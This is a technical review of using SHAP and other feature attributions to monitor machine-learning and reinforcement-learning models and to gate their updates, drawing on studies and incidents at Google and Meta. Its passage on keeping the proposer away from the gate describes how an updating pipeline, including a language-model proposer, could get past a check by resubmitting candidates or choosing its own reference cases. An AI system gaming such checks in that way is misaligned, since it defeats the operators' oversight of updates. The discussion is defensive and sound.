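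For behaviour, the first network takes states with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look identical once features are hidden, so its best prediction is their average, which is v(C). A second network takes a complete state and an action and returns the SHAP values of all the features at once. It is trained with the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, and a final correction spreads any remaining error equally across the features so that the values have the right sum. Outcome values need another network to estimate returns when the agent has partial information in one state.

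Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact outcome values, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would be too large for a gate meant to detect attribution differences of 0.02. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

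The largest versions of the game had 24 to 36 features and, at the top end, 280 billion or more states. Explaining behaviour in them took about two million training updates for the two networks together, a number that hardly grew with the size of the game. Nobody could check the accuracy of the resulting values, because exact values were infeasible to compute. A low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first. The paper gives no computing times.

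One variant drops the first network. Whenever training needs v(C), the variant draws one past state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output for that state. In the small game, this halved the total training for behaviour values and removed the carried-over error, but it saved little for outcomes. The variant also depends on finding matching states, which is difficult when features are continuous.

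When an agent keeps learning, its explanations have to be updated as its policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates for each policy update. At the two lower rates, the explanation error jumped when the agent's play suddenly improved, because the networks still partly reflected the previous policy. At 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low. This lag is particularly bad for a gate because it could make a large policy change look small. The operator can avoid the problem by freezing the candidate and training its explainer until the error stops falling.

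A candidate policy that has never run has no data of its own to explain. FastSVERL can reuse states recorded under older policies, giving more weight to those where the new policy is more likely to take the recorded action. This reduced the error in Mastermind, but data from the policy itself gave better results. In a smaller test, weighting was worse than no weighting unless the weights were rescaled to sum to one in each batch.

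### An agent examined before approval

*Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* (Asdikian, Amro and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations could help an operator decide if an agent was ready to deploy. A network slice is a virtual network that runs on shared physical equipment. The agent accepted or rejected requests for slices on a simulated network of 15 nodes, and an exact optimization program checked whether each request would have fitted.

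The agent accepted 42% of requests, all of which fitted. It rejected 29% that would not have fitted and another 29% that would have. Asdikian and colleagues used the behaviour game from Beechey and colleagues' framework to examine these unnecessary rejections. The most influential features described the state of the network, such as its free capacity and how well its nodes were connected. The processing power and bandwidth the customer requested were among the least influential, perhaps because the requests were all fairly similar.

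The optimization program, not the attributions, found the unnecessary rejections. The attributions gave a plausible reason for the agent's caution, but the rewards may explain the rejections just as well. The agent lost 0.4 for accepting a request that did not fit, gained 0.4 for rejecting one that did not fit, and received 0 for rejecting one that did. If a successful slice earned 0.5, then on immediate rewards alone the agent should reject any request with less than about a 62% chance of fitting.

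There are also doubts about the attributions themselves. The scale on the chart of average values runs to 6, but a SHAP value for a probability cannot exceed 1, so the chart must use other units or show attributions for another output. The agent also has a memory of earlier requests, and attributions for the 14 current features may not show the influence of that memory. Asdikian and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for checking an agent before approval, but they examined only one agent and did not test whether the explanations would lead an operator to approve good agents and reject bad ones.

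### A surveillance policy in changed surroundings

The study closest to a deployed monitoring system comes from SMAUG, a European project on port security. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* (Iriarte, Azoubel and colleagues, 2026) examines a policy that routes surveillance vessels towards places that need inspection. The policy receives a simplified picture of the port, with vessels in green, targets in red, obstacles in blue and open water in black. It outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right.

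Their method, FADMON, computes an attribution for every pixel with GradientSHAP. To choose the size of the background set, they drew 100 random backgrounds of each candidate size, measured how much the attributions varied, and settled on 200 images. FADMON rescales the attributions to the range found in the reference images, keeps the highest and lowest 2.5%, and sorts them. It then uses maximum mean discrepancy to test whether the new attributions have the same distribution as the reference ones.

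Iriarte and colleagues simulated six changed scenarios of 300 images each. Three had progressively more obstacles. In the other three, obstacles hemmed the vessel in: completely, with a little room to move, or with a gap that the policy could not reliably steer it through. They compared FADMON with the same statistical test on the input images and on the action probabilities, and ran everything 30 times. The mean p-values were:

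| Scenario | Input images | Action probabilities | Attributions (FADMON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.757 | 0.650 | 0.553 |
| More obstacles, 1 | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| More obstacles, 2 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| More obstacles, 3 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vessel hemmed in, 1 | 0.132 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vessel hemmed in, 2 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vessel hemmed in, 3 | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

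At the 5% level, tests on the attributions detected all six changes, but so did tests on the action probabilities, which take almost no computation to collect. The test on the input images had a mean p-value below 0.05 in only two scenarios. Iriarte and colleagues accept that the extra computation needed for the attributions does not directly improve detection.

The attributions added a diagnosis. The pixel attribution maps were generally fainter in the changed scenarios, which Iriarte and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the policy had less evidence to act on. With several targets in view, the maps showed strong positive and negative values on all of them, as if the policy favored several directions at once. An operator could not have seen this from the four probabilities. But these interpretations are based on example images, and nobody tested whether they help an operator fix the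 policy.

The detection results are probably optimistic. For each detector, the team chose the kernel width that best separated the changed scenarios from the unchanged one, but an operator would have no examples of future changes to tune on. The team had only one unchanged dataset, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The 30 runs reused the same images, so their agreement shows only that the random noise in the calculations was small.

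The bigger limitation for a gate is that the policy stayed fixed while the port changed. An update changes the policy, and FADMON as designed could miss a bad update. Its monitoring scheme builds a new set of reference attributions for every new version of the model, so the update's changes become part of the reference. The operator would have to compare the old and new versions' attributions on the same images before replacing the reference. Sorting the attributions also discards their positions, so if an update swapped the attributions of targets and obstacles, the sorted values might hardly change.

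### A new policy visits different situations

Suppose a patrol agent inspects every ship whose transponder is off and no others, and 20% of the ships it meets have theirs off. An update changes only the patrol route. The boat now spends more time in a smuggling area, where 60% of ships have their transponders off. If the background for each version is its own experience, and no other feature is correlated with the transponder, the behaviour attributions for inspecting a ship are:

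| | Old route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder off | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Transponder on | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Plain average | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The average absolute value has risen by half, although the rule for inspecting ships is the same. The plain average is zero for both routes. Beechey and colleagues prove that it is always zero for behaviour or prediction values averaged over the policy's own states, so an operator who tracked it would never see a change.

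The sea has not changed in this example. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not count a change in the data as a distributional shift if it comes only from the agent's learning. A drift detector monitoring the patrol's observations might still raise an alarm.

The remedy is to use the two-by-two design from the previous section, replacing the old and new data with the states that each policy visits. If both versions were compared on the same ships with a shared background, their attributions for inspection would be identical. Only the attributions for choosing a route would differ, because that is what the update changed.

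*I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by letting one act and checking what the other would have done in each state, then swapping their roles. A shadow trial does only the first half of this. The incumbent steers the boat, so the trial never reaches the places where only the candidate would have gone. To collect states from those places, the operator has to let the candidate act, either in a simulator or on a small part of the real task.

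Even then, only behaviour attributions isolate changes in how the system acts in a given state. The outcome depends on everything the policy does afterwards, so outcome attributions can differ between versions that would act identically in that state.

An operator can make simpler comparisons before computing attributions. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) finds the states where the current and new policies act differently, groups them into regions that a person can understand, and compares the expected results. The operator could then compute attributions only for those regions, though this would miss cases where both policies take the same action for different reasons.

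A check on learned actions can also work without attributions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to send users a notification and retrains its policy daily. Estimators use data recorded under the old policy to predict how well a new one would do, and these predictions determine which policies get a live test on part of the traffic. They estimate a policy's value directly, but they are unreliable for actions the old policy rarely took.

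### When a better policy lowers the audit score

The change in situations can also distort audits of other models used with the policy. Suppose a patrol succeeds only if its route is safe and it arrives in time, and a separate model scores routes for safety. The operator audits the safety model by using the AUC to measure how well its scores separate successful patrols from failed ones. Once an improved policy almost always picks safe routes, nearly all the remaining failures are late arrivals. The safety model correctly scores the routes of both late and successful patrols as safe, so its AUC falls towards 0.5.

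Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, express this as

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where q is the share of failures that meet the requirement the model scores. A_own measures how well the model separates successes from failures of that requirement, and A_cross how well it separates successes from all other failures. A model that judges its own requirement perfectly has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. If q rises from 20% to 90%, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.55 with no change in the model.

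In one experiment, a policy learned to propose engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a second requirement. Its success rate rose from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUC of the model that scored feasibility fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The AUC of a perfect judge of feasibility would have fallen similarly, from 0.83 to 0.52. When Cieślak and Łubiński tested the feasibility models directly on feasible and infeasible designs, the AUC was at least 0.94.

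Retraining the scoring model in response can make it worse. Another experiment used software for processing heart signals, which had to fit within a device's time and memory limits. The original scoring model identified violations of those limits perfectly. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the improved policy's output, with overall success as the label. Its AUC for violations fell by about 0.1 with a neural network and by 0.43 to 0.48 with boosted trees. When the retrained model helped choose among 16 options, the violation rate rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. Labeling violations correctly did not always prevent the loss, because the improved policy produced so few of them to learn from. Adding an equal number of the old policy's outputs, with correct labels, kept the AUC at 1.00.

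These audits measured accuracy rather than attributions, and none of the experiments involved a deployed monitoring system. An attribution check has the same weakness if its reference set comes only from the latest policy's experience. Situations that the old policy handled badly gradually disappear from such a set. This shifts the average attributions, and the operator can no longer use the set to see how a candidate would act if those situations came back. The operator should therefore keep states from past failures in the reference set, including those the incumbent no longer reaches.

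## How does a difference in attributions become a decision on the update?

A gate based on attribution differences can be fair only if the operator writes its rules before seeing the candidate update. An operator who picks the reference cases or the limits afterwards can make almost any update pass or fail.

### The steps of a gate

For a fraud model that retrains every night, the gate could work as follows.

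1. Before the first candidate arrives, freeze the reference set, the background set, the output to explain, the explainer's settings and the limits.
2. Explain the incumbent and the candidate on the reference set. Stop if either version's attributions don't add up to its score minus the base value.
3. Compare the results with the limits.
4. Reject the candidate if it breaks a rule that allows no exceptions. Hold it for review if it breaks any other rule. Otherwise, accept it.
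5. Give an accepted candidate a small share of the traffic first, and keep the incumbent ready to take over again.

The operator can still replace the reference set every few months, as long as no candidate is waiting for a decision at the time.

The incumbent stays in use while a candidate is on hold. This is safe only if the incumbent still works, and the operator may have started retraining because it was failing. A hold therefore needs a deadline, after which someone has to decide with whatever evidence is available, such as a labelled probe.

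Rolling back to the incumbent can also fail. If a data supplier has shut down a feed that the incumbent uses, the incumbent can no longer score live payments properly. The gate would not detect this, because the frozen reference set still contains the feed's old values. The operator should regularly run the incumbent on live inputs too.

### Limits on level and limits on change

A level rule limits how much a feature may contribute in the candidate, whatever it contributed before. For example, data from an outside supplier might be allowed at most 20% of the total attribution, measured as that feature's mean absolute SHAP value divided by the sum for all features. A change rule limits how far a feature may move from the incumbent, for example by no more than 5 percentage points. A candidate can pass one rule and fail the other:

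| Feature | Share in incumbent | Share in candidate | Level limit of 20% | Change margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier's data | 18% | 21% | Fails | Passes |
| Merchant's country | 2% | 12% | Passes | Fails |

The reasons for a level rule come from outside the model. The law may restrict the use of a feature, fraudsters may be able to fake it, or a supplier may be about to withdraw it. These reasons don't depend on the latest data, so a gate can automatically reject a candidate that breaks the rule.

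The operator also needs a reason for the exact limit. They could blank out the supplier's field in the reference set, count how many alerts change, and choose a limit that keeps that number tolerable. This test measures dependence on the supplier more directly than a SHAP share does, so there is a good case for making it a separate rule.

If the law forbids any use of a feature, removing it from the inputs is simpler than limiting its attribution. If the feature has to stay in the data, the gate should use interventional SHAP values, because with conditional values it could reject a model that doesn't use the feature.

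Level rules also need a fixed encoding of the features, because regrouping a feature's values can change its attribution. Patel's age bands showed this, and *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) also reports it. A pipeline that controls its own data preparation could therefore bring a feature's attribution below a limit without making the model rely on that feature any less.

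A change rule is harder to justify. Its margin has to be wider than the amount attributions move in harmless retrains, which the seed baseline can estimate. The operator also needs some evidence from past updates with known outcomes that larger movements tend to go with worse results. The operator should normally hold an update that breaks the rule rather than reject it, because a good response to concept drift can also break the rule.

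### A phishing detector with a limit of 0.05

*Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* (Reda, Taie and Shaheen, 2025) describes HAMF, a system that classifies web addresses as phishing or genuine. HAMF retrains when the inputs drift, when performance falls or when a feature becomes unavailable. If any feature's SHAP value has moved by more than 0.05, HAMF pauses deployment until someone has reviewed the update.

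Reda and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.05 in a preliminary validation phase. They say it marks a statistically significant deviation from the baseline without being too sensitive to ordinary fluctuations. In explaining it, they give no units, statistical test or false-alarm rate.

The units matter a great deal. For an address with a 50% probability of being phishing, a change of 0.05 in log-odds moves that probability by little more than 1 percentage point. A limit based on statistical significance also depends on the number of cases. An absolute limit can miss large relative changes, such as a tenfold rise in a feature's SHAP value from 0.005 to 0.05.

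In the main experiment, Reda and colleagues exposed HAMF and three other systems to phishing addresses disguised in new ways, for instance with look-alike characters.

| System | Time to detect the drift | Accuracy after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| HAMF | 18 seconds | 99.5% |
| Amazon SageMaker | 92 seconds | 96.1% |
| Kubeflow with MLflow | 300 seconds (assumed) | 95.8% |
| PhishBench 2.0 | No detection | 93.4% |

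Reda and colleagues assumed the figure of 300 seconds rather than measuring it. The combination of Kubeflow and MLflow, two open-source tools for running models, had no automatic drift detection, so they assumed that a person would take five minutes to notice the problem. HAMF's advantage over manual detection depends entirely on that assumption.

The experiment did not test the SHAP rule either. HAMF's alarm was triggered by the population stability index, which had reached 0.28, above the limit of 0.2. HAMF then retrained and deployed the new model in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to have reviewed it, so either no SHAP value had moved by more than 0.05 or the rule was not in force.

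Reda and colleagues ran an ablation study, switching off three parts of the system one at a time and measuring the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of phishing caught. They did not switch off the rule, so the study does not isolate its effect.

| Part switched off | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9956 |
| SHAP-guided replacement of features | 0.9821 |
| Drift detector | 0.9787 |
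| Fairness audit | 0.9954 |

The second row covers a different use of SHAP. When a feature becomes unavailable or unstable, HAMF uses SHAP to help find a substitute. In one test, it replaced AlexaRank, a measure of a website's popularity, with GoogleRank. The fall in F1 shows that replacing features helped, but not whether the 0.05 rule stopped any bad updates or how many good ones it delayed. Testing that would require running the same series of candidate updates, some deliberately damaged, with the rule on and off.

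Some of HAMF's limits also change over time. It retrains when the F1 score falls 5% below a baseline, then resets the baseline after each successful retraining. Small losses could therefore add up, as small attribution changes can. Five successive falls of 4%, each followed by a reset, would never cross the limit but would lower the original score by about 18%.

### Keeping the proposer away from the gate

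An updating pipeline can get a bad candidate through a gate by submitting enough of them. Suppose each harmful candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the pipeline can retrain with a new seed after each failure and submit up to 20 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the pipeline can also choose the reference set, it may select one that leaves out the cases where the candidate has changed most.

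Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, separated these roles in a hotel-pricing simulator. A language model proposed edits to a table of room prices. It saw only summaries of how its prices differed from those of a benchmark policy in 12 types of situation. It could not see the revenue, the benchmark's rules or the final test cases, or change the metrics. Other programs checked each edit, scored the candidates and chose one. The chosen edit was then tested once on 5,000 new booking episodes.

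Zhu and Chang compared the language model with simpler editing programs. They measured how closely each edited policy matched the benchmark by adding up the absolute differences between the two policies' shares of decisions at each price. The sum is 0 when both policies choose each price equally often and 2 when they have no price in common.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Distance from benchmark's price mix |
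|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 |
| Language model's edits | 108.47 | 0.266 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 |
| Guided search | 99.70 | 0.074 |
| Random search | 93.90 | 0.090 |

All three search programs matched the benchmark's price mix more closely than the language model did, yet they all earned less than the starting policy. They found roughly the right mix of prices but used them in the wrong situations. When Zhu and Chang compared choices in the situations the benchmark had encountered, tree search came closest of all to the benchmark.

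An attribution difference is also a distance between two versions, so a pipeline that searched for candidates with small differences could fail in the same way. The evidence is indirect because Zhu and Chang used one simulator and no SHAP values. They also did not let a proposer control its own test, so they could not measure how much separating the proposer from the test helped.

At a bank, a separate team could own the reference set and the limits, and store them where the pipeline cannot change them. To repair a failed candidate, the engineers need some detail about why it failed, but every detailed report makes it easier to tune the next candidate to the gate. The team can limit this by keeping a second reference set for the final check and counting the attempts before each candidate that passed.

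### Full tests for some accepted updates

Once a gate is in use, the operator learns least about the updates it accepts, because they go live without the review and possible labelled probe that held updates get. If small attribution differences stopped being a sign of a safe update, the operator might not be able to tell from the held updates.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses the same problem for products built on language models. The gate in that work releases updates that raise an offline test score a lot, drops those that lower it a lot, and sends the rest to an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. Schultzberg proves that data from the A/B tests alone are compatible with any proportion of harmful updates among the releases, from none to all.

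A simulation shows how harmful this can be. The gate checked 150 updates per round and was supposed to keep the share of harmful releases to at most 10%. From the seventh round on, the simulation changed the relation between scores and outcomes so that raising the true score by more than 2 percentage points brought less and less benefit. This can happen when developers learn to improve the score without improving the product.

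The share of harmful releases rose from about 5.6% before the change to 31% after it, or about 6 of the 19 releases in each round. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When a random 40% of the accepted updates also went through an A/B test, a monitor using those results detected it in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 rounds after the change. The average number of harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run.

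An operator with an attribution gate can do the same by fully testing a random sample of accepted updates. The sample must be random because results from only the updates that look suspicious would not represent the rest. A fraud model that changes every night is live for only a day, so the bank would release the update without delay, have the old and new versions both score that day's payments, and compare them when the labels arrive.

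Testing 40% of updates may be too expensive. A bank that accepted 300 updates a year and tested one in ten would run 30 tests. If 5% of accepted updates were harmful and the tests reliably identified them, the bank would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. It could also test a few rejected candidates to learn how often the gate blocks good ones.

A record of full tests would also show whether the gate's measure predicts harm. Schultzberg tried the scoring gate on 183 past headline experiments from the website Upworthy. The score was a language model's rating of how informative each headline was. It explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, so the gate sent every headline to an A/B test. If attribution differences predicted harm that poorly, an attribution gate should not accept any update without a full test.

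### Can a reviewer recognise a harmful update?

A held update goes to a person, who may assume that a newer version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people judge updates. They recruited 280 participants online and showed them an agent moving around a small grid. The agent gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava.

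In each of five rounds, participants corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. The experimenters warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep, but they saw different boards:

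- the board on which they had just corrected the agent
- a board chosen at random
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

The display made a large difference when the update was harmful, as measured by the average score over 18 boards. Participants who saw the familiar board chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while those who saw the board with the largest difference did so 72.7% of the time. For helpful updates, the gap between these groups was small. Participants' ratings did not match their accuracy. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, and those who saw the familiar board felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent.

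This is a good reason to show a reviewer the cases where two versions differ most, instead of typical cases or averages. However, the experimenters could pick the most revealing board because they knew each policy's true score, and an operator still waiting for fraud labels has no equivalent. The operator could choose the payments with the largest attribution differences, or those where only one version raises an alert, but Solomon and colleagues did not test either method. Their participants were also not experts, and a bank's reviewers may be more suspicious of updates.

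### Do SHAP explanations help analysts?

Several studies have given people explanations of single alerts and measured how accurately they judged the alerts. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an early example, describes two experiments with 159 people, mostly students. In the first, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases without SHAP values and then the same cases with them. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

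The second experiment used a model of school grades with 13 features instead of five, and again found no significant difference in accuracy. But SHAP did affect what people noticed. In one case, 11 of the 29 people with SHAP values mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without SHAP values. In the first experiment, participants also treated an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct. Someone who did this when reviewing an update might approve a harmful one because its attributions looked sensible.

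A newer study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), also found no gain in accuracy from any of the eight versions of Shapley values it tested. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with one of these explanations and some with none. The explanations consistently made participants more confident. A SHAP chart could likewise make someone reviewing a held update more confident in a wrong decision.

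One experiment with a broader tool had a better result. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant for classifying network intrusions with 13 people who were not security analysts. The assistant suggested which information to examine and showed SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack, but did not recommend an answer. Accuracy improved by 21.1%, and participants took 24% less time. The assistant's choice of information may account for much of this improvement, so the result does not show that SHAP values help on their own.

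The form of an explanation can also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% |
| Short written rationale | 71% |
| Statement of what would have changed the recommendation | 78% |
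| Confidence bars with an optional rationale | 82% |

None of the four used SHAP. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that explanations help overall. Participants also saw only four alerts of each kind. Still, novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, which is a concern because developers have begun to use language models to put technical explanations into words. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, recommends using language models to translate attributions into terms that analysts use. It also reports that explanations are more useful in analysts' existing tools than in a separate display.

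In all these studies, people judged whether a single alert was correct. No one used the attributions of two versions to decide which to release, so the studies are only indirect evidence about a gate. Still, an operator should not expect a SHAP chart alone to help a reviewer catch a harmful update. The reviewer should also get the payments on which the two versions disagree, any outcomes already known for those payments, and the results of a labelled probe.

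An operator can test its reviewers by occasionally adding deliberately damaged candidate updates to the queue, with a technical block on their release, and recording how often the reviewers reject them. If the reviewers approve most of these updates, holding updates for review adds delay but little protection.

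## Has attribution monitoring caught real faults, and does it beat simpler tests?

Attribution monitoring has helped engineers at Google and Meta find broken features in production. Both companies used it to diagnose problems with a model's inputs, not to decide on updates. In most direct comparisons, a simpler test has done about as well, though few of those comparisons used SHAP.

### A feature that lost its data at Google

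*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident from October 2019. Claudiu Gruia, an engineer at Google, worked on models that recommend content to billions of people a day. A monitoring service alerted him that one feature, F1, had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. F1 came from another team, and an infrastructure migration had left it without data for many cases. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Features F4 and F6 gained importance in F1's place, and accuracy recovered.

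Taly and Sato do not name the attribution method behind the alert, so the case is not evidence for SHAP in particular. Their article also promotes a new attribution-monitoring feature in Google's cloud service, and it gives no count of false alarms or missed faults. Counting the missing values in F1 would probably have revealed the same problem.

The attribution alarm did show that the missing data mattered to this model. Taly and Sato point out that an input's drift score does not measure how much the predictions depend on that input. Attributions are in the units of the model's score, so an engineer can compare numeric, categorical and image features on one scale and start with the one that matters most.

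The repair itself changed the attributions substantially. On cases from before the migration, the old model would have relied heavily on F1 and the retrained one much less. On cases from after it, F1 would have contributed little in either model, but F4 and F6 would have contributed far more in the retrained one. A strict gate would have held the update with either set of cases as its reference, leaving the failing model in use.

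An operator who has confirmed that an input is broken can avoid this by writing down the expected change before retraining. Here, F1's attribution should fall and those of related features should rise. A reviewer could then release a candidate that matches the expectation and does well on the available labelled cases.

### Corrupted features in Meta's advertising models

*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for advertising models that train continuously on users' responses. In such models, one corrupted feature can distort what the model learns about other features. Suppose the fault makes the model overestimate how many people will click on an ad. The advertising platform shows the ad more often, and fewer people click than predicted. The next version learns from these poor results and associates them with all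 of the ad's features, including the sound ones. Some models also use other models' outputs as inputs, so the damage can spread from one model to another.

Meta's engineers detect such problems by dividing the number of predicted responses by the number observed, and they investigate when the ratio is far from 1. This check relies on labels, which the company has within minutes or hours. The engineers then use attributions to find the cause among thousands of features.

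The system compares cases from the anomaly with cases from an earlier period, preferably the same hour on the previous day. It loads a saved version of the model that has not trained on data from either period and uses it to explain up to 10,000 cases from each. It then ranks the features by how much their typical attribution has changed, and experts investigate the top 30. The same fixed model is used for both periods, and no candidate model is involved.

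The attributions come from feature ablation, which replaces each feature with a fixed default value and is a form of the occlusion used in Delta-Audit. Vishnampet and colleagues did not test SHAP.

The evaluation tested the method on 11 corruptions, ten artificial and one based on a real fault. For comparison, it also ranked features by the change in their correlation with the model's output, which requires no extra runs of the model.

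| | Attributions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted features in the top 30 | 15 of 22 (68%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Cases with at least one corrupted feature in the top 30 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 10 |

The correlation method did not apply to the real fault. In the ten cases both methods covered, attributions found 13 of the 20 features (65%).

Three of the corruptions changed the average prediction by less than 0.25%, so monitoring average scores would have shown almost no change. Attributions ranked the damaged feature in the top 30 each time, while correlation did so only once. But when three randomly chosen features lost half their values, correlation found all three and attributions found only one.

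Vishnampet and colleagues did not compare either ranking with a count of missing values. In four of the cases, values went missing, and these cases account for 14 of the 22 corrupted features. Attributions found only seven of those 14, mainly because the model had hardly used the others. A count of missing values would probably have found nearly all 14. Meta's experts see the change in each feature's coverage beside the ranking.

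The case based on a real fault is better evidence for attribution monitoring. An advertising model used two features produced by another model, and an encoding error made their decoded values about 30,000 times larger. The advertising model had barely relied on these features before, but their importance rose from 0.003 to 0.63 and from 0.008 to 1.18, making them its two most important features. The engineers then added a rescaling step inside the model to make it more resistant to such faults.

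For a model with about 1,000 features, the calculation takes about 20 million runs, one per feature for each of 10,000 cases from each of two periods. KernelSHAP at the default setting described earlier would need about 81 million runs with a single background case and about 8 billion with 100.

Meta also tried using the same calculation as a continuous alarm, but too few of the alerts pointed to real corruptions because corrupted features were hard to distinguish from other changes in labels or behaviour. The company still found the stored attributions useful for speeding up investigations triggered by something else.

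### Production reports since 2024

Later evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring of all kinds, including changes in feature attribution. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. Live evidence is therefore scarce for simpler monitors too.

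*DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for supply-chain forecasting, uses SHAP for diagnosis, as Meta did with attributions. It reports that changes in SHAP values identify the causes of drift and guide repairs better than forecast errors alone. It doesn't establish whether attributions can be used to judge a new version of the model.

### Do attributions change before a model fails?

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured how much warning attributions give before damage occurs. They used a fixed classifier to sort graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as accounts joined by payments, into two classes. A second trained network estimated how important each link was to the result. These estimates are not SHAP values.

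In the artificial data, either of two patterns of links, A or B, was enough to identify a positive graph. A then gradually faded from the data, followed later by B. The classifier could stay accurate as long as B remains, but the importance scores should shift from A to B as soon as A stops being useful. The warning period runs from that shift until the classifier fails.

Szandala and Raczkowski used a strict test to determine when the classifier began to fail. For each graph, the classifier gave a set of possible classes that was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time, and they counted failure from the point where that rate fell below 90%. They used labels only for this test. They ran each scenario with 30 random seeds, and each run had 130 steps with 64 graphs per step.

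Their main measure tracked how much importance was lost by the types of link the classifier had relied on most. It gave no useful warning in one scenario, so they added a second measure, which tracked how importance was divided among the types. The combined monitor raised an alarm when either measure moved. The table gives the median number of steps from the alarm to the failure, which is negative when the alarm came late.

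| Change in the graphs | Main measure | Combined monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Links in A thin out | 9 | 14.5 |
| Points in A disappear | 13 | 13 |
| Points in A disappear while harmless links appear | 8 | 8 |
| Links in A reroute through new points | −14 | 8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 | 0 |

The main measure raised no alarms in 30 runs with a harmless change. The combined monitor raised one false alarm in the ten harmless runs not used to tune it. When links multiplied in the background, the classifier failed in all 30 runs. The main measure raised no alarm in any of them, and the combined monitor raised an alarm in 29.

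The warning depended on whether the classifier had learned to use B as a fallback. Of the 30 models, 18 still classified well after the researchers deleted A. For those 18, the median warning was 29 steps when A's points disappeared. For the other 12, the median alarm in the gradual scenarios came 3.5 steps late. An operator can test for such a fallback before deployment, but needs to know which pattern is likely to fade.

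A much simpler test counted how many links each point had and compared the counts with earlier ones. Szandala and Raczkowski set every method's threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in the harmless runs. The link-count test then gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main attribution measure and 5 for the combined monitor. It also detected the background change in every run.

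One attribution measure did better than the link-count test, with a median of 10.5 steps. It followed individual links instead of types, so it works only if each point keeps the same identity over time, which made it unsuitable for changing graphs. The columns of a payments table do keep their identity, so this measure may be the closest equivalent to a SHAP monitor for fraud, although nobody has tested this.

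When all the methods used the same default threshold, the link-count test raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs, while the main attribution measure raised none. The better method may depend on whether the operator has enough data from uneventful periods to set a threshold for each method.

The results on real Bitcoin transactions were similar. Szandala and Raczkowski took small networks around known transactions and introduced a gradual change. The main attribution measure raised an alarm in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before the classifier's errors rose, and had no false alarms in 15 unchanged runs. The link-count test gave 32 steps of warning but had two false alarms. The attribution measure needed about a fifth as much computation in their software.

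The data also included a real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. No label-free monitor warned of it in any of the 15 runs. The method is designed for gradual harm that occurs naturally, but it has not yet been tested on any.

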